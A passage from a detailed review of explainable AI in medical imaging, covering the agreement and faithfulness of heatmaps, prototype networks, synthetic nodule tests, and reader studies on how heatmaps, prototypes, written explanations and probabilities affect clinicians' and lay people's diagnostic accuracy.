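Without a record of what the network used, the next best test is whether several methods give the same map of the same prediction. Such agreement would at least be consistent with all of them being right. Sigut and colleagues trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma, five of each of four architectures, and compared the maps by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correlations with a randomised network's maps reached about 0.25 at most, which gives a rough baseline.

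Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.943, as expected because SmoothGrad averages gradients. The median correlation between plain gradients and integrated gradients was 0.401, and Grad-CAM and occlusion agreed poorly with every other method and with each other. The methods define "contribution" differently, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. But a clinician who sees one map can't know that another standard method would have coloured a different part of the eye.

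The same method can also give different maps for networks that are all reasonably accurate. The 20 networks had balanced accuracies (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) between 87% and 97% on the original test images. Within each architecture, each network was trained with a different fifth of the training images left out. For two of the four architectures, the median correlations between these networks' maps were between 0 and 0.25. Between architectures, the average correlation was about 0.125.

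Arun and colleagues treated such instability as a flaw in a heatmap method. They trained the same architecture twice and compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. For collapsed lungs, SmoothGrad scored 0.176 and XRAI 0.643, while the outputs of two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. Sigut and colleagues object that an image may contain several redundant signs of the disease, so two networks may learn different signs and perform equally well. A faithful method should then give different maps. This objection is a good one, and XRAI illustrates how high repeatability can also mislead. Its maps were the most repeatable of the eight methods, but maps that barely depend on a network's weights will be repeatable whatever the network has learned.

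When a vendor retrains a product, its accuracy may stay the same while the red area on its heatmaps moves. Clinicians who had learned to interpret the old maps would not know whether the model's reasoning had changed.

### Glaucoma maps at other clinics

Glaucoma enlarges a hollow in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and thins the rim of tissue around the hollow. In eyes with modest damage, the rim thins mostly in its lower and upper parts on the temporal side (nearest the temple). In moderately advanced disease, it thins most in the temporal part between them. Sigut and colleagues divided each image into the background and six sectors of the disc, and counted how often each region had the largest share of a heatmap's brightest pixels. They dropped guided backpropagation and one other method for failing the label test, averaged over the remaining seven, and repeated the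 count on three public datasets.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy of the 20 networks | Lower temporal sector, predicted glaucoma | Lower temporal sector, predicted healthy | Background, predicted glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 87–97% | 17.2% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| REFUGE | 81–89% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 77–85% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| G1020 | 49–53% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 28.2% |

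When the networks predicted glaucoma on images from the original source, the temporal and lower temporal sectors ranked first and second in importance, which partly fits the medical criteria. The upper temporal sector, which should also matter, ranked fifth. On the other datasets this partial match disappeared, and in two of them the background ranked first.

Sigut and colleagues suspect a link between how well a network generalises and how sensible its maps look. The G1020 figures reveal little about this link, because the networks were guessing there and had no sound evidence to map. The REFUGE figures are more informative, since the networks still worked fairly well. The background became more prominent than every sector of the disc, but the lower temporal sector was still about twice as prominent in predicted glaucoma as in predicted health, so some of the medically relevant signal remained.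 The count is also not adjusted for area, so it favours large sectors.

The background may also contain useful signs of glaucoma. Sigut and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers hid the optic disc completely. The results suggest that networks can detect glaucoma from the surrounding retina, possibly from its nerve fibre layer, so a specialist who rejected every map with colour outside the disc might reject sound predictions. For a clinic that buys such a system, the finding mainly means that the examples in a brochure, which are made from the developer's own images, don't show what the maps will look like for the clinic's patients.

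### Finding shortcuts

A heatmap that misses the disease can be useful because it can reveal what the network relied on instead. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray on which both of their networks wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung. All four kinds of heatmap highlighted a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat this condition. The tube predicts the label in the training data, but a network that relies on it will do worst on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

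They also cite a 2021 study by DeGrave and co-authors, which showed that some networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on the left and right markers and on bright areas at the edge of the film. They regard this as evidence that explanation methods are valuable, and it is fair evidence that the methods are valuable to developers. Tests on images from the same hospitals as the training data would have shown excellent accuracy without revealing what the networks relied on.

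These shortcuts occupied a particular place on the film, and a person who saw colour there could recognise that something was wrong. Many shortcuts lack these properties. If one hospital's machines give every film a slightly higher contrast, the clue is spread across the whole film, and Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that their map would then be fairly even and could not isolate the source. A shortcut inside the lung is no easier to spot, because everybody expects red over the lung.

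Someone also has to look at the films on which a shortcut appears. Wienholt and colleagues averaged the strength of each square's score over the whole test set and found that the influential squares formed the shape of a pair of lungs, with little weight at the margins. The network is therefore unlikely to rely on markers for most patients. But an average can hide a shortcut that appears on one film in fifty, and the chest tube wouldn't stand out because it lies within the lung-shaped area.

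Heatmaps are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected shortcut than for discovering one. In Zech and colleagues' comparison of hospitals, the drop in AUROC showed that something was wrong, though not what, without anyone having to recognise a clue. A developer who sees such a drop can use maps to look for possible causes and then test each one by covering it in the image. A clinician with one patient and one map has no such comparison and cannot run the test, so a clean-looking map should not reassure them that the network has no shortcuts.

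### What the prototypes show

In a prototype network, the matched patch contributes to the prediction, so the scrambling test is less useful. It is still unclear whether the prototype shows anything medically relevant and whether a trivial change to the image would alter the match.

Prototypes often settle on unexpected parts of an image. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note that Chen and colleagues saw some of ProtoPNet's prototypes settle on the background of the photographs and proposed removing them after training. INSightR-Net predicts a position on a scale from prototypes with numerical labels. When its developers trained it to estimate age from ultrasound scans of the fetal brain, as a comparison for a newer design, a random selection of its prototypes showed mostly background and skull. The skull could be informative,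 since the head grows with age, but a matched patch of background would be of little use to a doctor.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compares prototypes with boxes that physicians drew on mammograms and on images of polyps in the bowel. It measures overlap by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The mean score was 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Two boxes of equal size with a score of 0.25 share 40% of their area. A prototype box that lies wholly inside the physician's box but is a quarter of its size gets the same score, so a low score may mean that the prototype shows part of the lesion rather than the wrong place. The large standard deviation is more troubling because it implies that many matches overlapped very little while others overlapped well, so a clinician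 would have to judge every match separately.

A good-looking match can also be fragile. Schlinge and colleagues cite work by Hoffmann and co-authors, who found that ProtoPNet struggles with traces of image compression and with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. Adversarial examples are mostly a security concern, but the compression problem could arise in ordinary use if a hospital stores its films in a different format from the training data. The radiologist would then see two patches that look alike and a similarity score that partly reflects the file format. According to Schlinge and colleagues, Hoffmann and co-authors do not reject prototype networks for this reason but want users to know about the problem.

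### A prototype network that learned nothing

Wienholt and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on their chest films and got an average AUROC of 0.502, about the same as guessing. For 13 of the 14 labels, the best threshold they found classified every film as positive. PIPNet, a later prototype network, produced meaningful predictions for only two labels, "no finding" (AUROC 0.837) and "support devices" (0.613).

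The most likely cause of the poor results is the training rather than the idea of prototypes. Wienholt and colleagues used the public code with default settings, which its developers had chosen for images with one label each. When a film shows both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, ProtoPNet's separation cost pulls its features in opposite directions, because each label counts as a wrong class for the other. They add that the network keeps only the best match anywhere on the film, which works better for a bird's beak than for a diffuse haze, and that some findings were very rare. They did not test any of these explanations.

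Other results support the first two. XProtoNet, which treats each disease separately and adapts the size of the matched area, did far better than chance on chest films. Wienholt and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't public. Schlinge and colleagues describe a simple repair for ProtoPNet, though they devised it for pictures of animals. It changes the training penalty and averages the cluster and separation losses over all of an image's labels. The figure of 0.502 is therefore poor evidence against prototypes in medicine, but it does show that a network that works on birds may not work on chest films. It is also a reason to check accuracy first, because a network that has learned nothing can still display a box, a matching patch and a similarity score.

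Prototypes have given better results on electrocardiograms. Medical students rated the prototypes from Song and colleagues' method highly, and after fine-tuning with labels, the method also outperformed ordinary prototype networks on the full datasets. Heartbeats repeat in much the same form, which may make it easier to find segments that represent a whole condition. But the students rated whether an example looked representative, and a representative example can still be the wrong comparison for a particular patient.

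### Nodules with a known rule

All of these tests are limited because the right explanation is unknown. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *FunnyNodules* by using software to generate the images, which are abstract shapes that resemble lung nodules. The software builds each shape from six attributes, including roundness, spiculation and brightness, and computes a score from 1 to 5 by a fixed rule. It also records which pixels show each attribute, for example the spikes for spiculation.

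In part of the rule, the effect of a nodule's shape depends on whether the nodule has internal structure (a small textured spot). An oval shape raises the score by 2 and a round shape lowers it by 2 if there is no spot, and these effects are reversed if there is one. To test whether networks had learned this, Gallée and colleagues generated nodules that differed only in roundness and the presence of the spot, and plotted the networks' predictions. The networks followed the rule for nodules without the spot but not for nodules with it.

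The networks' accuracy gave little sign of the fault. With 1,800 training images, four of the five networks were within one point of the true score on at least 99.7% of test images, though this lenient criterion may have hidden part of the fault. The fault would have been even harder to find on real scans, because no one can obtain a scan of the same patient's nodule with a rounder outline.

Two explanations from the same network can also differ in accuracy when checked against a known answer, so testing one doesn't validate the other. HierViT, a vision transformer that predicts the attributes before the score, shows a prototype for each attribute. Depending on the attribute, the prototype had the right value in 88% to 100% of cases, again counting values within one point as right for most attributes. The attention maps followed the general contour of the nodule but corresponded poorly with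 the pixels that defined each attribute. Gallée and colleagues judged the maps by eye, from a few examples.

Even here, we know only what is in the images, not which parts of them the network uses. A network might infer a nodule's size from a short stretch of its edge, and a heatmap that highlighted only that stretch would be faithful to the network but miss most of the recorded region. Changing one attribute at a time avoids this problem because it measures how the network itself responds. But it can't show how the network would behave on a real film, where ribs may cross the nodule, a tube may run beside it and the patient may have other diseases.

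## Experiments in which clinicians saw heatmaps, prototypes or similar cases

Researchers can use stored images to test whether a heatmap is faithful or well placed, but they need a reader study to learn what clinicians do after seeing it. In a reader study, clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without a given form of help. In several such studies, the model's prediction helped clinicians a good deal, while the heatmap or example shown with it added little on average. That small average can result from two larger effects that cancel each other out, so the design of the comparison matters.

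### What to compare with what

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age, the time since the pregnancy began, from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they saw the estimate along with the model's prototypes. The estimate alone therefore accounts for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day improvement, which leaves 1.4 days for the prototypes. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare AI with the explanation against the same AI without it.

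These experiments also have to report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose a heatmap makes clinicians follow a model more readily, so that their accuracy rises by 5 percentage points when the model is right and falls by 20 when it is wrong. If the model is right on 80% of cases, the average effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. Reporting only this average would hide the fact that the heatmap reduces underreliance and increases overreliance, with equal and opposite effects on average accuracy.

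A good explanation would help clinicians tell the model's correct predictions from its mistakes, so their accuracy would rise both when the model is right and when it is wrong, or at least rise in one case without falling in the other. If their accuracy rises when the model is right but falls when it is wrong, the explanation has only made them more likely to agree with the model.

### Heatmaps that should have exposed a biased model

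A heatmap that reveals a shortcut could protect a patient if the clinician noticed that it highlighted the wrong area and discounted the prediction. Jabbour and co-authors tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They also showed the clinicians predictions, some from a standard model and others from models they had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

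Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps raised accuracy in both rows, as good explanations should. But with the biased models they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be chance. Most clinicians who saw a map pointing to the wrong evidence apparently did not read it as a warning. This seriously weakens the idea that heatmaps let doctors catch a faulty model, because the fault here was deliberate and the maps showed it more plainly than heatmaps usually would in practice.

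A study of brain tumours suggests that heatmaps can add little even when the method is chosen for its faithfulness to the model. Jin and co-authors (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas on 25 MRI scans each, with heatmaps from SmoothGrad, the most faithful to their model of 16 attribution methods. The neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and the neurosurgeons had nearly matched the model's score of 88.0% before they saw any map. Jin and co-authors argue that the maps lacked the reasons or clinical descriptions that would have helped a doctor recognise a wrong prediction.

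### Similar cases instead of a prediction, or beside it

Early evidence on examples was discouraging, although they ought to help more than heatmaps because they show what the network matched as well as where. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and co-authors had 302 raters diagnose skin lesions with different kinds of AI help. The raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each of seven diagnoses, but it did not improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses. However, the similar images replaced the probabilities, so raters had to infer from the pictures what the probabilities would have shown directly. The result therefore does not show that similar images are useless alongside a prediction.

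The same study also used heatmaps for teaching. The maps suggested that the network used the skin around one kind of sun-damaged lesion as a clue. After experts had checked that the clue made sense, the researchers taught medical students to look there. The students' rate of correct diagnoses for that lesion, without a heatmap on the screen, rose from about a third to almost a half.

Prinster and co-authors (2024) compared the two kinds of explanation directly by showing 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. A local explanation marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and a global one showed a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar case. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with the similar case. The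 marked area was more persuasive whether the advice was right or wrong, although the difference was small for wrong advice. Physicians followed wrong advice so often with either explanation that the choice between them seems to matter less than the assistant's error rate. Because every physician saw an explanation, the study cannot show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

### Ten sonographers and a prototype model

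Nicolson's study does make that comparison, using prototypes that the model relies on for its own estimate. Each clinician judged 65 images in each of the three stages. The further improvement of 1.4 days with the prototypes had a p-value of 0.6, which is almost uninformative with ten people. From the published means and standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from about 4 days worse to about 7 days better. Comparing each clinician with themselves would probably have given a narrower interval, but Nicolson and colleagues analysed the stages as if different people had taken part in each.

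Individual responses varied widely. Nicolson and colleagues counted how often each clinician's estimate agreed with the model's:

| Clinician | Agreement with the bare estimate | Agreement with the estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% |
| 1 | 29% | 37% |
| 4 and 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 97% | 69% |
| Mean of all ten | 70% | 73% |

The mean hardly changed, but one clinician came to accept nearly all of the model's estimates and another began to reject almost a third. Some clinicians became less accurate with the prototypes. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose error had fallen (r = −0.74), but a hospital would learn this only after they had used the explanations. Nicolson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's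 usefulness were unrelated to its influence on their prescriptions, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere.

The study also measured how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they relied on it when its estimate was better than their own first one and did not when it was worse. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, a change that could again be due to chance. In the last stage, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying it. Their larger errors are partly understandable, because sonographers normally measure the fetus on the screen and nobody had trained them to judge its age by eye.

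The prototypes made the clinicians slightly more confident without making them trust the model more. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could be chance, and comfort with using such software in practice fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost confidence in the model because its prototypes did not match their own way of estimating age. A prototype that faithfully shows an unfamiliar method may well have this effect, but whether the clinician should then trust the model less depends on how well that method works.

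### Six radiologists and the named attributes

Proto-Caps should avoid that mismatch, because it explains its rating of a lung nodule through attributes that radiologists already use. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six radiologists 36 nodules. The radiologists saw only the predicted malignancy for twelve nodules, the prediction and attribute scores for another twelve, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the other twelve. The model was wrong on half the cases in each group.

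The radiologists did best with scores and prototypes together when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did worse with both than with the prediction alone, while scores by themselves made little difference. Their confidence in the model's wrong predictions also tended to rise with more explanation. This pattern is consistent with the explanations, which used the radiologists' own vocabulary, persuading them whether or not the model was right.

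The evidence is weak, though. Each combination of display and AI correctness was tested with only six nodules and six readers, Gallée and colleagues report no significance tests, and different nodules appeared with different displays. If the six misjudged nodules in the prototype group happened to be harder, accuracy would have dropped without any persuasion. Five of the six radiologists said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the prototypes did. One reason they gave was that the attributes reminded them of the criteria for malignancy. A checklist of the same attributes without AI might have had some of this effect, but the study did not test one.

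### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

Two experiments on melanoma gave dermatologists explanations that combined text with marked regions of the lesion. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and co-authors, 2024), compared with AI without explanations, the explained version raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but did not significantly raise their accuracy. More confidence without more accuracy is not obviously an improvement, because it helps a dermatologist who hesitates over correct diagnoses but makes a wrong diagnosis harder to reconsider.

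The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain in accuracy. It recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explainable AI than with AI that gave no explanations, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. They also looked at more points of the image when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that disagreement made them work harder.

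So an explanation that names the signs a specialist looks for can help, though the gain looks small across the two studies. Language models can now produce such text for any image, which raises the question of how it affects readers who are not specialists.

### Written explanations for 623 lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared heatmaps, similar cases and written explanations with a bare prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The 623 participants in the first experiment had no medical training. Each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12 and wrong on two. Everybody answered twice, with and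 without the AI, and saw one of four displays:

- the predicted diagnosis with the model's confidence
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images from the training data
- the prediction with a few written reasons

The software chose the similar images only from those with the diagnosis that the AI had predicted. If the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, all three examples were melanomas, so they could not show that the mole also resembled harmless ones. The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an older vision-language model from OpenAI, which received the photograph, the AI's diagnosis and an instruction to explain that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the network that had made the prediction, so it was justifying the diagnosis, and its reasons could match the network's computation only by coincidence.

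The heatmaps may also have been poor. Xu and colleagues took them from the last layer of a vision transformer, and Wall and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from that layer can be nearly blank.

With AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes for each display, in percentage points, were:

| Shown with the photograph | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
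| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Both the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong increase down the table. No display helped people to spot the AI's mistakes. The displays differed only in how strongly they moved people towards the AI's answer.

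Written explanations swayed participants more than heatmaps or similar images did, even when the explanations were poor. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poorly, text still raised accuracy by roughly 11 points more than heatmaps and 9 more than similar images. When the AI was wrong, a well-rated text lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than a well-rated heatmap did. In one example, the AI took an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match. This was partly true and is a recognised warning sign, but it misled because the reader could not judge how much weight to give it.

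When the AI was wrong, written reasons made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The last column of the table seems to contradict the warnings about written reasons, since they gave the largest average gain. That average depends on the AI being right on ten of 12 photographs. For an AI that is right on a share *a* of cases, written reasons beat the bare prediction if their extra gain outweighs their extra loss:

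$$(13.4-8.6)\,a > (21.1-14.6)(1-a) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a > \frac{6.5}{4.8+6.5} \approx 0.58$$

If the effects stay the same at other levels of accuracy, written reasons help more than they harm only when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The corresponding thresholds are 44% for heatmaps and 51% for similar images.

Showing lay people the AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong, so it helps on average only if the AI is right more than 63% of the time (14.6 / 23.2). On these figures, any AI accurate enough to help lay people in this way is also accurate enough for the written reasons to raise their average accuracy further. This result is more favourable to the written reasons than the phrase "double-edged sword" suggests.

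The 58% break-even point is unreliable because the differences used to calculate it are uncertain. After adjustment for people's age, sex and other characteristics, the 95% interval for the extra gain from text ran from −2.4 to +12.6 points, and the interval for the extra loss ran from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 1.3. Neither difference was significant by itself. A true extra gain of 2 points and a true extra loss of 10 would fit both intervals and would move the break-even point to 83%, which is how often the AI was right in the experiment. The evidence that text widened the gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong (p = 0.032) is stronger than the evidence that text raised average accuracy above that of the bare prediction (p = 0.102).

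The assumption of fixed effects is also doubtful. People who used an AI that was wrong four times in ten might notice and follow it less, which would reduce both the gain and the loss. A less accurate AI might also make its extra mistakes on moles that look obvious to people, so people would be harder to mislead.

The calculation also counts every error equally. In the experiment, AI mostly reduced false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the smaller rise could be chance. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons added, per 100 decisions, about 4.0 right answers where the AI was right and 1.1 wrong answers where it was wrong. If each extra wrong answer does more than 3.7 times as much harm as each extra right answer does good, written reasons do more harm than good overall, even at the experiment's accuracy. A missed melanoma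 could easily be more than 3.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary appointment, but these averages don't show how many of the extra errors were missed melanomas.

### Physicians and the harder task

Xu's second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. Their task was much harder. They saw photographs of inflammatory and other skin diseases, half on light skin and half on dark, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time.

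AI raised this by 21.5 points overall. Here the gain was largest with the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, compared with 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the published article for MIT, reports that clinicians recognised the AI's mistakes and performed best without an explanation.

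Both conclusions are uncertain. The 8.1-point difference between text and the prediction alone has an interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so it is not significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also points out.

The physicians may well have been more critical than the lay people, but the change in accuracy cannot show that they were better at resisting the AI's mistakes. Someone who is right on 11.5% of cases cannot lose 21 points of accuracy, however willingly they follow wrong advice. A physician who could not identify a rash, and then copied the AI's wrong answer, would count as wrong before and after.

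If they had copied every AI prediction, their first choice would have been right about 79% of the time, but with the AI's help it was right only about 33% of the time. Their top three choices included the right answer in about 60% of cases. So when the AI was right, they often seem to have put its suggestion lower on their list or left it out. This caution may have protected them from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant they relied far too little on its correct predictions.

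Because the two tasks differ, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, presents this as evidence that clinical experience protects against wrong advice. But the measure again mixes skill with deference. Most participants saw only two or three wrong predictions. If a physician saw two, ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of cases, the chance of getting both wrong would be 78% (0.885²), and the physician could then count as deferential. For a lay person who was right on 69.7% of moles, the chance would be only 9%. This also weakens the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with, since the definition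 tends to select less accurate people.

One result favours giving physicians written explanations. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), although the explanations did not make them more accurate. This could matter more than a few points of accuracy, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients.

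Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in radiology when they compared several formats in which a language model can present its diagnosis. Physicians were 7.2% more accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only the answer (p = 0.040). They were 9.7% more accurate than when it gave a list of alternative diagnoses, so the list apparently did no better than the answer alone. The first difference is modest evidence, because with several formats compared, one could come out ahead by chance. Still, the study is a useful counterweight to Xu. Step-by-step reasoning gives an expert specific claims to dispute, for example when the text mentions a finding that isn't on the scan. A short list of reasons in favour of a diagnosis contains fewer such claims, especially if the model was instructed to defend the answer.

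### Deciding before the AI answers

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In each experiment, half of the participants decided alone and then saw the answer. The other half saw it with the photograph, decided, and then reconsidered after the answer had disappeared from the screen. Deciding alone first is meant to give people a diagnosis to compare with the AI's answer, whereas people who see the AI's answer first may look only for signs that support it.

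Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, with non-significant differences of 0.5 points for the lay people and 2.0 for the physicians. The reason to decide first is that people may then defer less to the AI. When the AI came first, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, although this was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those with written reasons.

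Columbia's account calls this a weak point in the physicians' resistance, and both it and Zewe recommend that users form their own view first. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each group, so the 19-point increase amounts to only three or four physicians. The increase also depends on the measure of deference that partly reflects skill.

The advice to decide first is still reasonable. Doing so did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, and it leaves a record of what the clinician thought, so a hospital can later see how often the AI changed a correct diagnosis. But it takes time, and people may cling to a first answer that the AI could have corrected. The sonographers in Nicolson's study all made an unaided estimate before they saw the model's, and they underrelied on the model more than they overrelied on it. The study does not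 show that the order caused this, since nobody saw the model's estimate first, but the result is a reason to test how the order affects underreliance too.

### Artificial cases and chosen error rates

All of these experiments used stored cases, and most gave the clinician less information than a real consultation would. Xu's physicians had a photograph and no history or examination. Gallée's radiologists had one flat slice of each nodule, although they normally scroll through the whole scan and adjust its contrast. They said the format was unusual for them, and Gallée and colleagues think this may have made them easier to influence. A doctor who can feel the lesion or see last year's scan has other evidence to weigh against a persuasive explanation, so wrong advice could do less harm in a clinic than in these studies. It could also do more, because clinicians in an experiment know that somebody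 is checking their answers and have fewer interruptions.

The researchers also chose how often the AI would be wrong. In Gallée's study it was wrong in half the cases, although Proto-Caps is right on about 93% of nodules by its developers' lenient measure. Frequent errors give a small study enough wrong predictions to analyse, but they may put readers on their guard. With a model that is wrong once in 14 cases, a radiologist could go days without seeing an obvious mistake and begin to check less carefully. Sessions of 12 or 36 cases are too short to show whether this happens, or whether clinicians gradually learn which heatmaps to distrust.

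The results for text explanations may become outdated sooner than the others. Xu and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and generated each explanation once, using a single prompt that may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model with a different prompt could generate reasons against the diagnosis as well as for it, or omit the justification when the diagnosis doesn't fit the photograph. Testing whether lay people would then catch more of the AI's mistakes would require another experiment with the same control, a prediction without an explanation.

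## Experiments in which clinicians saw uncertainty

Clinicians shown a heatmap have to work out for themselves whether the prediction is wrong, whereas an uncertainty estimate is meant to show them when it might be. Ideally, they would follow the model when its uncertainty is low and rely on their own judgement when it is high. Seeing a confidence score does not guarantee this. In Xu's experiment, lay people saw the prediction with its confidence, and their accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the prediction was wrong. The most detailed evidence from clinicians concerns the simplest estimate, the predicted probability itself.

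### Radiologists with the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. In the largest of three versions of the experiment, each radiologist read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four combinations. In the other two versions, radiologists read the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how far each radiologist's own probability moved. Many findings on a chest film have no definitive test, so the reference diagnosis was the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

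The AI, a 2019 network that uses only the film, had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The AI made little difference on average, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. When it gave a probability below 0.2, meaning it was sure that a finding was absent, the radiologists' error fell. When it gave a middling probability, they did worse than without it, so they failed to discount the model when it was unsure. Seeing the AI's probabilities also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Too few films scored above 0.8 to show what happens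 when the model is sure that a finding is present.

### Counting the same opacity twice

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's score, *p*₀, with the probability afterwards, *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

*E* is the evidence in the AI's score, the logarithm of the factor by which the score changes the odds of disease. An ideal reader would set both weights to 1 and include in *E* only what the score adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88. They also treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same film.

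Suppose 10% of films show an opacity, and for one film a radiologist puts the probability at 0.50 and the AI puts it at 0.30. Compared with the 10% rate, the AI's 0.30 raises the odds of an opacity by a factor of 3.9, so under the fitted weights the radiologist's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.59. But if the AI usually gives about 0.50 to films that this radiologist finds doubtful, 0.30 is lower than expected and should reduce the radiologist's estimate.

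Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what independent treatment of the AI's score would do to them:

| Treating the AI as independent evidence points the radiologist | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, without exaggerating the evidence | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| The right way, but exaggerates the evidence | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

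Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to +0.002, which is why the average shows no benefit.

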